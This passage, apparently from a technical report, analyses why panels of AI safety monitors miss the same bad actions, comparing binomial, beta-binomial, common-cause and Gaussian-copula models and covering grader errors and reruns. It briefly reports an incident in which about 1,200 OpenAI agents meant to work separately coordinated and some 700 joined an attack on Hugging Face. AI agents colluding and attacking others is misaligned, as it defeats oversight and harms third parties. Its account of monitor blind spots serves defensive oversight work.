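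*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* came about five years after the first results. In it, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults can't replace that test, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some joint failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

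The reply is convincing on that point, but the experiment covered only one small task, as Knight and Leveson stressed. The task may also have been unusually prone to joint failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the task's specification combines many conditions with OR, so a mistake about one condition changes the result only on inputs where all the others are false.

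Suppose the mistakes in two programs occur independently at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and are visible on the same share *s* of inputs. The programs then fail at rates *r*₁*s* and *r*₂*s*, and fail together at rate *r*₁*r*₂*s*. This joint rate is 1/*s* times what it would be if the failures were independent, so if *s* is 1%, joint failures are 100 times as common. The same would be true of two monitors behind a shared filter if a miss counts only when the filter also lets the action through.

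The critics were right that careful development removes many shared faults. Bishop describes a later project with stricter control of specifications and more testing, in which 11 of 12 versions ended up free of known faults. But the dispute is still relevant, because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examine whether programs written by language models fail independently.

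### Why separately built monitors miss the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee published a theoretical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone makes separately written programs fail together.

For monitors, let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a monitor built by a certain process will miss it. Suppose two teams separately build monitors by that process. For a case with difficulty θ, each monitor has a chance θ of missing it, and since the teams worked separately, the chance that both miss it is θ². Averaging over all cases gives

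P(both miss) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average of θ, which is also the miss rate of a typical monitor. The second step is the definition of variance rearranged. Independence predicts *p*², and the variance can't be negative, so joint misses are always at least as common as independence predicts. They are equally common only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose 80% of bad actions are easy, with a difficulty of 5%, and 20% are hard, with a difficulty of 30%. The average miss rate is 10%, and the variance in difficulty is 0.01. Two monitors therefore both miss 2% of bad actions, twice the rate under independence, and the correlation between their misses is 0.01/0.09, or 0.11. A panel of ten such monitors would miss 15% of the hard actions and almost none of the easy ones. Its overall miss rate would be 3.0%, about 18 times the binomial figure, even though no team had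 copied another's work.

Littlewood and Miller later pointed out that difficulty can depend on the method. If monitor A comes from one process and monitor B from another, each case has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all bad actions are long attacks and half are short. Method A misses 18% of the long attacks and 2% of the short ones, and method B does the opposite. Each method has a miss rate of 10%, but a monitor using A and a monitor using B would both miss only 0.36% of bad actions, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Two monitors using the same method would both miss 1.64%.

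The effect on the panel is larger. Ten monitors built by method A would miss 1.1% of bad actions. With five monitors from each method, every bad action is checked by the earlier mix of five monitors with a 2% miss rate and five with an 18% miss rate, so the panel misses only 0.077%.

Bishop reports a case of negative dependence from an experiment with reactor-protection programs. Two programs had faults in similar functions. One program's faults always produced a 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other's always produced a 0 when it was 1, so these faults could never make both programs wrong at once. Other pairs of faults in the same programs had strong positive dependence, so an operator can't assume without testing that different designs have opposite weaknesses.

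### Separating difficulty from shared weaknesses

Two monitors may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for all monitors or because the two share a particular weakness. Replacing one of them is more likely to help if they share a weakness.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, developed a test of whether models fail independently and applied it to 18 language models from six families. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology. For each pair of models, the researchers measured a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong, so that the pair's own errors would not make a question look difficult.

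They then used logistic regression to estimate each model's chance of error at each level of difficulty. Multiplying the two models' chances gives the expected rate of joint errors if their errors are related only through difficulty. For example, if each model gets 5% of a group of easy questions wrong, both should be wrong on about one question in 400. If both are wrong on eight in 400, difficulty is a poor explanation for the joint errors.

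The test statistic is the average excess of joint errors over this expectation, with more weight on easy questions. To judge whether an excess could be due to chance, Kuai and colleagues simulated models whose errors depended only on question difficulty and calculated the same statistic. Since 18 models form 153 pairs, they also corrected for the number of tests.

They found significant dependence within families, such as among the Llama models. A companion test, which looked for models choosing the same wrong answer, also linked models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When three of the models judged others' answers to new questions, each judge's approvals tended to be less reliable for models with which it had more excess joint errors (rank correlation 0.51). Without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlation fell to 0.29 and was no longer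 significant.

The method can overstate or understate shared weaknesses. Sixteen models give only a rough measure of difficulty, so differences in difficulty that the measure fails to capture can look like a shared weakness. The test would also miss a weakness that all 18 models share, because it would count that weakness as difficulty and remove it.

An operator calculating how often a panel of monitors fails should not adjust for how hard each bad action is to detect at all. As Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs, from an operational viewpoint it doesn't matter why they fail on the same input. A bad action that passes because it was hard for every monitor to detect does the same damage as one that passes because of a flaw in the monitors' shared training data.

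### Converting yes-or-no correlations

After measuring a correlation, the operator usually uses it in a model of the whole panel. Many such models assume that each monitor has a hidden, normally distributed score and misses when this score passes a cut-off. The correlation in these models is between the hidden scores. It is usually much larger than the correlation between the same monitors' misses, because reducing a score to a yes or a no discards most of the information in it.

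The tetrachoric correlation is the hidden correlation that would produce the observed table of joint results. With monitors A and B, a miss rate of 10% puts each cut-off at 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The tetrachoric correlation is the value *r* that solves

P(both hidden scores exceed 1.28, if their correlation is *r*) = 0.0182,

since A and B both miss 1.82% of actions. The solution is about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the yes-or-no outcomes.

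If the operator mistakenly enters 0.09 into the model instead of 0.22, the model predicts that A and B both miss 1.3% of actions and that the panel of ten has a miss rate of 0.76%. With the correct value, it predicts a miss rate of 2.2% for the panel, about three times as high.

The conversion also depends on the miss rate. If each monitor missed only 1% of actions, the same hidden correlation of 0.22 would appear as a yes-or-no correlation of about 0.03. An operator who changes a monitor's threshold therefore can't keep using the old yes-or-no correlation. The operator can keep using the tetrachoric correlation, but only if the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution. A two-by-two table can't test this assumption, because some tetrachoric correlation fits any such table.

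### When the grader is wrong

*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (Chen, 2026), a study of how often many models fail together, shows how easily the data can mislead. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. If all 67 are wrong on a question, no voting rule or other way of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one. The all-miss rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, therefore limits how accurate any combination of the models can be.

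The first version of the study, in June 2026, reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 questions, or 5.2%. A hidden-score model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. (Using yes-or-no correlations instead of tetrachoric ones would have lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the gap look 32-fold instead of about 2.5-fold.) The excess over the prediction also grew as more models were added. A shared cause would produce this pattern, because added models can correctly answer some questions that the others miss, but not those that the shared cause makes every model fail.

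In September 2026, Chen published an audit that traced the failures on all 17 questions to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen of the questions had defective grading. For example, some reference answers were in a form that no response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", so the grader marked correct answers wrong. The other question involved a truncated answer. After the corrections, at least one model answered each question correctly, and the best single model scored 98.8%.

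Other results from the first version changed too. Chen had removed the answer options from 79 difficult science questions and reported that all the models failed the same 10. Most of those 10 were impossible to answer without the options. In a new run on 54 questions that could be answered without them, there were no questions that every model failed under the main grading rule, but there were four under the strictest rule, which required all five judges to agree. The number of competition programming problems that every model failed also fell to zero once the grader accepted every valid output for problems with more than one. Across all the benchmarks, only one question that every model failed remained. It was one of 124 in a general-knowledge test, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

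The corrected study removes the original evidence for a shared weakness on these questions, but it doesn't show that the models fail independently. On each of the 330 questions, at least one of the 67 models was right, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.9% on the rate at which all of them fail together. Even so, pairs of models can still often fail together.

A faulty grader produces the same statistical pattern as a shared cause because it affects every model at once. Labeling a harmless action as bad can do the same in a test of monitors, because good monitors won't flag the action and the test will record a miss for each of them. Suppose ten monitors are independent and each misses 10% of bad actions, but one test case in 100 has the wrong label and none of the monitors flags it. The pairwise correlation will appear to be 0.083, close to the 1/11 in the earlier example. The panel will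 appear to miss 1.2% of bad actions, about seven times its true rate.

No calculation on the table of results can distinguish these explanations, so the operator has to read the cases that every monitor missed and decide whether the actions were actually bad. These cases are usually few, but they influence the estimated tail more than any others.

Reading the failures is necessary even when experts have reviewed the problems beforehand. Three experts independently checked each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the company's later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

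If the list of failures is too long to read, reviewers can use statistics to decide where to start. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) flags benchmark questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unusual for a test of a single ability. An obvious example would be a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged for expert review were faulty.

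Reading only the failures introduces its own bias, because it can remove false misses but never finds bad actions that the grader wrongly recorded as flagged. The operator should also read a random sample of the remaining cases. It is best to write the rule for discarding faulty cases before seeing which cases the monitors missed, as Chen did when choosing the 54 science questions for the new run. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to find fault with every case that makes the panel look bad.

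## Replacing the binomial with a model of shared failures

The binomial formula still works for monitors with shared weaknesses if the operator applies it to one level of difficulty at a time and then averages over the levels. As in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, let θ be the difficulty of a bad action, the chance that a monitor misses it. If the monitors err independently once θ is fixed, then

P(*i* misses out of *n*) = E[C(*n*, *i*) · θⁱ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ],

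where E is the average over bad actions. The plain binomial is the special case in which θ is the same for every action.

The formula above applies to any group of monitors that meets two conditions. The monitors are interchangeable, so that only the number of misses matters and not which monitors missed, and the operator could keep adding monitors of the same kind without limit. A theorem of de Finetti shows that the misses must then follow the formula for some distribution of θ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same theorem to a language model's repeated attempts at one problem.

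The average of θ is each monitor's miss rate *p*. Its variance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the pairwise correlation. For ten monitors with a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 1/11, the variance is about 0.008. Many distributions have this average and variance, and the models below differ in which one they use.

### The beta-binomial model: difficulty varies smoothly

The beta-binomial model assumes that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The statistician J. G. Skellam described the model in 1948, as a binomial whose success chance differs between sets of trials. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses it for votes among a language model's answers, gives the parameters in terms of the miss rate and the pairwise correlation:

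α = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The chance of *i* misses is then

P(*i* misses) = C(*n*, *i*) · B(*i* + α, *n* − *i* + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package.

For the panel of ten, α is 1 and β is 9, so the share of bad actions with a miss chance above *t* is (1 − *t*)⁹. About 39% of bad actions have a miss chance above 10%, 4% above 30%, and 0.2% above 50%.

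Taking the monitors one at a time shows how the misses cluster. The first monitor has a 1/10 chance of missing. If it misses, the action is probably harder than average to catch, and the second monitor's chance of missing rises to 2/11. After two misses, the third monitor's chance is 3/12, and after nine, the tenth monitor's chance is 10/19. If *i* of the first *k* monitors miss, the next one misses with chance (1 + *i*)/(10 + *k*). The chance that all ten miss is the product of the ten chances from 1/10 to 10/19, which is 1 in 92,378.

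With these parameters, out of 92,378 bad actions, on average 1,287 get exactly five misses, 495 get six, 165 get seven, 45 get eight, nine get nine, and one gets ten. These add up to 2,002, so the system-miss chance is 2,002/92,378, or 0.0217, about 13 times the binomial figure of 0.0016.

### The common-cause model: one event disables every monitor

Reliability engineers usually start with a different model, in which components fail separately most of the time but an occasional event makes them all fail together. For monitors, the event might be an input so long that every monitor receives a truncated copy, or a disguise that works on the language model they are all built on.

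Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit the usual version of the beta-factor model to Fleming. It splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and events that make the whole group fail. The beta factor is the share that comes from those events, and is unrelated to the β of the beta distribution. The model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Typical beta factors are between 1% and 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their design, environment or maintenance.

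These engineering models count failures over time, but the same split works for misses per action. Let *c* be the share of bad actions that every monitor misses because of the common cause. On the rest, the monitors miss independently with chance *q* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which keeps each monitor's overall miss rate at *p*. The chance of at least *k* misses is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × (binomial tail from *k* upwards, with miss rate *q*).

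To match a given pairwise correlation, the operator solves *c*/(1 − *c*) = ρ*p*/(1 − *p*). For the panel of ten, the right side is 1/99, so *c* is 1%. On the other 99% of bad actions, each monitor misses independently with chance 1/11. The common cause accounts for 1 of the 10 percentage points in each monitor's miss rate, so the beta factor is 10%, at the top of the range for well-designed equipment.

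With *q* at 1/11, the binomial tail for five or more misses is 0.00106. The panel's miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00106 = 0.0110, about seven times the rate for independent monitors. Even a beta factor of 1%, the bottom of the range, would raise the miss rate from 0.0016 to 0.0026.

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, apply a similar model to AI validators that check software changes. With probability ρ, a check falls in a shared blind spot of the underlying models, where the validators behave as one and either all miss or all catch the defect. Otherwise they are independent. The chance that all *K* validators miss is

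ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ᴷ.

If three validators each miss 20% of defects independently, 0.8% of defects get past all three. At ρ = 0.3, 6.6% do. Prifti and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. In this version, ρ is exactly the pairwise correlation. Setting it to 1/11 for the panel of ten gives a system-miss chance of 0.0106, close to the 0.0110 from the beta-factor version.

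A shared event can raise every monitor's chance of missing without making them all miss. In the binomial failure rate model, which Lagos and Ávila also describe, each event gives every component the same chance of failing, independently of the others. Suppose that each monitor has a 50% chance of missing on about 4.9% of bad actions and an 8% chance on the rest. The miss rate is again 10% and the pairwise correlation 1/11, but the system-miss chance is now 0.031. In this example, a weakness that gives each monitor a 50% chance of missing on about one action in twenty leads to a higher system-miss chance than one that makes every monitor miss on one action in a hundred.

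### The Gaussian copula: a hidden difficulty shifts every monitor

A copula joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, so a modeller can set each monitor's miss rate separately from the dependence between monitors. The Gaussian copula uses hidden normal scores like those behind the tetrachoric correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies it to the errors of language models and cites Li's 2000 work on correlated loan defaults as an example of its long use in credit-risk modelling.

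In the one-factor form, monitor *j* has the hidden score

*Z*ⱼ = √*r* · *U* + √(1 − *r*) · *e*ⱼ,

where *U* is the difficulty of the action, the same for all monitors, and *e*ⱼ is noise belonging to monitor *j* alone. Both are standard normal. The monitor misses when its score exceeds a cut-off *h*, which is 1.28 for a miss rate of 10%. For an action of difficulty *U*, each monitor therefore misses with chance

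θ = Φ((√*r* · *U* − *h*) / √(1 − *r*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The hidden correlation *r* has to be about 0.22, the tetrachoric value, because 1/11 is the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes. An action of average difficulty then has a 7% chance of being missed. This chance rises to 35% for an action two standard deviations harder than average, and to 56% at three standard deviations. Averaging the binomial tail over all difficulties by numerical integration gives a system-miss chance of 0.0223.

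The copula can also handle panels whose members are not interchangeable. Each monitor can have its own cut-off, and a full correlation matrix can replace the single factor, so that some pairs are strongly correlated and others barely correlated. The matrix can include negative correlations, such as those between a monitor built to catch long attacks and one built to catch short attacks. The common-cause and beta-binomial models can't represent negative correlations, because the variance of θ can't be negative.

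### Same miss rate, same correlation, different tails

All the models of dependence in this table have a miss rate of 10% per monitor and a pairwise correlation of 1/11. The last column gives the chance that a third monitor misses an action that two others have missed.

| Model | Five or more of ten miss | All ten miss | Third misses after two have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial (independent) | 0.0016 | 0.0000000001 | 10% |
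| Common cause | 0.0110 | 0.01 | 59% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.0217 | 0.000011 | 25% |
| Gaussian copula | 0.0223 | 0.000024 | 26% |
| Partial common cause | 0.0309 | 0.00005 | 36% |

Miss rates and pairwise correlations therefore do not determine the tail. In every row except the binomial, a given pair of monitors misses together on 1.82% of bad actions, so no test on pairs could tell these models apart. They differ only in how often three or more monitors miss the same action.

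Which model is most pessimistic depends on how many monitors must miss. The chance of five or more misses is twice as high under the beta-binomial as under the common-cause model. The chance of six or more is lower under the beta-binomial, at 0.0077 against 0.0101, and the chance that all ten miss is lower by a factor of more than 900. About 91% of system misses in the common-cause model involve all ten monitors, while about 64% in the beta-binomial involve exactly five.

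Lagos and Ávila found the same thing in much larger systems. They set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise beta factor of 20% and applied them to networks of 30 components. The average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.24 to 6.0. The lowest average came from a model in which components either fail alone or all fail together. About one event in 121 destroys all 30 components, and the rest destroy only one. The highest came from the binomial failure rate model, in which each event has a 20% chance of destroying each component. Its events are typically much larger, but the chance that one destroys all 30 is about 10⁻²¹.

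### A larger panel stops helping

Under independence, the operator can make system misses as rare as desired by adding monitors. With 100 monitors, where a bad action passes if 50 or more miss it, the binomial tail is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. Shared failures put a floor under the system-miss rate:

| Model | 10 monitors, 5 or more miss | 100 monitors, 50 or more miss | Unlimited monitors, half or more miss |
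|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.0016 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.0217 | 0.0029 | 0.00195 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.0223 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 |
| Common cause | 0.0110 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

In a very large panel, the share of monitors that miss an action is almost exactly θ. The action passes if θ is above one half, and adding more monitors does not change this. The floor on the panel's miss rate is therefore the share of bad actions that more than half of all monitors of this kind would miss. This is 0.5⁹, or 0.195%, for the beta-binomial and 1%, the probability of the common cause, for the common-cause model.

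Increasing the number of monitors from ten to a hundred reverses the ranking of the three dependent models, moving the common-cause estimate from lowest to highest. This happens because extra monitors can outvote scattered misses but don't help when an action makes them all fail. The ninety extra monitors cut the beta-binomial estimate by a factor of seven and the common-cause estimate by only a tenth.

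Turkmen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the copula. They consider a panel that must decide whether statements are true or false, half of them true, with equally accurate models and equal hidden correlations. As the panel grows without limit, its error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*),

which is above zero for any positive *r*. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.22, this gives the 0.0034 in the table. Majority voting is already the best decision rule in their setting, so a cleverer way of combining the votes would not lower the floor.

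### The effective number of monitors

A popular shortcut replaces the correlated panel with a smaller independent one. It divides the number of monitors by the design effect, 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, which Bay and Yearick trace to the survey statistician Kish. For ten monitors with a correlation of 1/11, the effective number is 5.5. If the operator rounds down to five independent monitors and lets an action pass when a majority of them miss, the system-miss chance is 0.0086. This is correctly higher than the original binomial figure, by a factor of five, but it is below all the dependent estimates and only 40% of the beta-binomial one.

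Rounding up to six monitors, with an action passing when at least half miss it, gives 0.0159, which is above the common-cause estimate and below the others. The result changes by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the number of monitors is rounded up or down, so it isn't reliable enough for setting a threshold.

The shortcut does worse in bigger panels. A hundred monitors with the same correlation have an effective number of ten, and ten independent monitors have a system-miss chance of 0.0016. For the hundred monitors, the beta-binomial estimate is 0.0029 and the common-cause estimate is 0.01. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 11 here, so it correctly shows that adding monitors will soon stop helping, even though the miss rate calculated from it is wrong.

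Bay and Yearick state that the formula is exact for the variance of the share of successes, and they analyse other quantities, such as the chance of at least one success, separately. A system-miss rate depends on the whole distribution of θ, which the variance alone doesn't determine.

### How well a copula fitted real errors

Turkmen and colleagues tested their copula on the errors of 12 language models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 4,183 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, and turned each into two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The models judged each of the 8,366 statements true or false, and on average they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

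For each of the 66 pairs of models, the researchers found the hidden correlation that reproduced how often both were wrong. The average was 0.55. They then generated artificial errors from the fitted copula and compared them with the real ones. The joint error rates of pairs had to agree closely because the fit had used them. The distribution of the number of models wrong about the same statement was a more informative comparison because the fit had not used it, and the artificial and real distributions still looked very similar. Repeating the exercise with 13 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave a similar match.

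This is good evidence that a copula can extend from pairs to larger groups when errors are common, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The researchers fitted the copula to the same data they compared it with, and they judged the match from plots. Even with thousands of statements, a plot can look right when the last bar is wrong by a factor of ten. If the copula predicted that all 12 models would fail on 0.1% of statements and the true figure was 1%, the difference would be hard to see next to the bars for much more common outcomes.

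The June 2026 version of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reported an error of this kind, a 30-fold underestimate of how often 15 models all failed, but Chen withdrew the finding after the grading audit. Credit modellers already knew that a Gaussian copula needed a higher correlation to match extreme losses than ordinary ones.

The study mainly aimed to choose small panels from the 12 models. The researchers added one model at a time, each time picking the one whose answers gave the most new information about the truth. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and 17.1% for the best single model. The results varied by about 0.8 points between random splits of the data. The small gains are consistent with a high floor on the error rate. By the formula above, an unlimited panel of models with the average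 error rate and a correlation of 0.55 between every pair would still be wrong about 19% of the time. The five chosen models did better than that because most of them were more accurate than average.

### Choosing a model when joint misses are few

An operator who has run all ten monitors on the same bad actions can compare each model with the full distribution of misses per action. Most actions have few misses, so this uses much more data than the joint misses alone. For 1,000 bad actions, the models predict the following averages:

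| Monitors that miss | Binomial | Beta-binomial | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 474 | 382 |
| 1 | 387 | 263 | 382 |
| 2 | 194 | 139 | 172 |
| 3 or 4 | 69 | 102 | 54 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.6 | 22 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |

The beta-binomial and common-cause models differ clearly even in the top row. When actions vary widely in difficulty, there are many that every monitor catches, offset by a fair number that three or four monitors miss. With only 200 actions, the beta-binomial predicts about 95 with no misses and the common-cause model predicts about 76, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

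The operator usually compares the models by maximum likelihood, finding the parameters that make the observed counts most probable under each model and then comparing those probabilities. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used this method to compare the Gaussian copula with three other copulas across 16 language models and four prompts, and the Gaussian had the best average fit. That test covered only two events, a model's refusal to answer a question and its error when forced to answer, so it couldn't show whether the Gaussian copula would fit the joint failures of ten monitors.

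Fitting each pair separately works badly in a small test. On 100 bad actions, two monitors from this panel miss together fewer than two times on average, and in 16% of such tests they never do. When they never miss together, the fitted hidden correlation is −1, even though the two monitors have a mild positive correlation. If the operator has no reason to think some pairs are more closely related than others, a single correlation fitted to all 45 pairs is much more stable.

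Cases that every monitor missed strongly influence the choice of model. The beta-binomial gives only a 0.2% chance of even one such case in 200 actions, so a single one is strong evidence against it, provided the action was labeled correctly. The absence of such cases is less informative, because a 1% common cause would produce none in 13% of tests of that size.

Some shared causes are too rare to affect the fit. Suppose the beta-binomial describes the panel correctly, except that a shared cause makes every monitor miss the same one in 1,000 bad actions. A test on 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no such action, and the other counts would look almost the same. This hardly matters for the panel of ten, where the true system-miss rate would be 0.0226 instead of 0.0217. For a panel of a hundred, the rate would rise by about a third, from 0.0029 to 0.0039.

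When the counts don't show which model to use, knowing how the monitors work can help the operator choose. If the monitors all call the same language model, or all read inputs shortened by the same program, the operator has reason to include a common-cause term even if the test shows no sign of a common cause. If they were built separately and differ mainly in how they handle hard cases, the beta-binomial or the copula is a more natural starting point. The plain binomial is rarely a good default. On repeated judgements by language models, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that the binomial underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the beta-binomial did so in 26.

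A cautious operator can combine the models by using the beta-binomial for varying difficulty and adding a common cause at the highest rate consistent with the test. If none of 1,000 independent bad actions got past all ten monitors, the 95% upper limit on the rate of a common cause is 0.3%. Adding it raises the estimate for ten monitors from 0.0217 to 0.0246. For a hundred monitors of the same kind, the estimate roughly doubles, from 0.0029 to 0.0059, assuming the same cause would make them all fail.

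## How far repeated checks by one model fail together

The easiest way to build a panel of ten monitors is to run one monitor ten times. The ten verdicts on an action can differ, because language models choose their words partly at random, but they are not independent. When researchers measure the correlation between repeated runs of one model, they usually find a value between 0.4 and 0.95. A correlation of only 1/11 was enough to make the panel of ten miss 13 times as many bad actions as it would have if its verdicts were independent.

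### Why a second run is not a fresh trial

When an operator reruns a monitor on the same action, the monitor's weights and prompt stay the same, and only the random choice of words changes. If the monitor took a vague user remark as permission the first time, it will probably do so again.

When one monitor is rerun on the same action, θ is the chance that a single run misses it, and the runs are independent given θ. The reruns share all of the monitor's quirks, unlike separately built monitors, where one may catch an action that another misses. Sharing quirks pushes θ towards 0 or 1, and the correlation between misses on different runs towards 1.

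Bay and Yearick tested this on a public log in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems in five sessions, making 256 attempts per problem in each session. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would predict (a correlation of 0.0007). Across all the problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40. Nearly all of that correlation therefore came from differences between problems.

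Runs are independent given the case only if they can't influence each other. Copies of one model that communicate don't meet this condition, because one copy's decision can change what hundreds of others do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident for the evaluation group METR, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

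The correlation also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperatures near zero, repeated runs give almost the same output, so the correlation is close to 1. A higher temperature makes the runs differ more, but it can make each one less accurate.

### Ten judgements worth less than two

Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation between a model's repeated judgements in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first posted in October 2025 and later revised. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. People had already labeled every answer as right or wrong, and accepting a wrong one is equivalent to a monitor's miss. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of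 52,500 judgements, all at a temperature of 0.7. One prompt left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself.

Of the 250 answers, 150 came from a set in which half the answers are correct. On these, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. By the design-effect formula, ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and no number of judgements would be equivalent to more than two. Larger models did not reliably have lower correlations. Under the standard prompt, a model with 1 billion parameters had the highest correlation and one with 26 billion had the second highest.

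One of the prompts also asked the model to rate each item's difficulty. The ratings accounted for at most 35% of the extra variance, and less than 15% in four of the six models where the comparison was possible. An operator therefore can't rely on a model to flag the cases it gets wrong every time.

### Mistaking consistency for accuracy

Correlated judgements are especially misleading when an operator has no labels and estimates the error rates from how often the judgements agree. A latent class model does this by treating each item's true status as unknown and finding the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

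Suppose a monitor passes a bad action in all ten runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing a bad action, this would happen once in ten billion bad actions, so a binomial latent class model classifies the action as harmless. The model therefore counts consistent misses as correct verdicts, which lowers the estimated miss rate.

Zhang and Martinez fitted a binomial and a beta-binomial version without using the human labels, then checked the results against them. Seven models, three prompts and two sets of answers gave 42 settings. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true error rate:

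| Error rate | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, balanced set | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Wrong answers accepted, harder set | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Correct answers rejected, balanced set | 5 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Correct answers rejected, harder set | 0 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The binomial intervals for accepting wrong answers failed in all 42 settings. They were about 4 percentage points wide on the balanced set, and the estimated sum of the two error rates was typically 31 points too low. The beta-binomial intervals did much better, but partly because they were so wide, averaging 53 points on the same set.

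Most of the beta-binomial's failures on the harder set came from seven settings where the model had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Agreement alone can't show that a judge is worse than chance, because the verdicts would fit equally well if "right" and "wrong" were swapped throughout.

In simulations with known error rates, the beta-binomial was also inaccurate when the correlation was very high. With a true total error rate of 25%, ten judgements per item and a correlation of 0.75, its estimate was 10 points too low on average, while the binomial's was 17 points too low. Doubling the number of judgements made little difference. If a monitor nearly always repeats its first verdict, the repeats provide almost no evidence about whether that verdict was right, so the operator needs some labeled cases.

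Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their correlations hold for other tasks or for proprietary models. But judging answers is closer to monitoring than most tasks researchers have tested repeatedly, and the binomial model failed in every setting they tested.

### Repeated runs on programming problems

The correlations are similar when models write code. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. The researchers used the site's own tests to judge whether a program passed.

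The median intraclass correlation, excluding two systems with inconsistent settings, was 0.74 under one prompt and 0.77 under the other. Under the first prompt, correlations for individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Five runs on each of 99 problems make 495 results, but these are not independent trials. A confidence interval that treated them as independent was only about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With the correct interval, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking of models were too close to separate. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model.

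Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate of the correlation. An estimate from half of the problems was off by about 0.1 on average. An operator with a set of known bad actions can likewise run the monitor two or three times on each action to estimate the correlation, and spend the rest of the budget on new actions.

The exact figures depend on the benchmark. Many of the problems were either easy or far too hard for a given model, which raises the correlation. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one temperature setting.

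### Why more votes can stop helping

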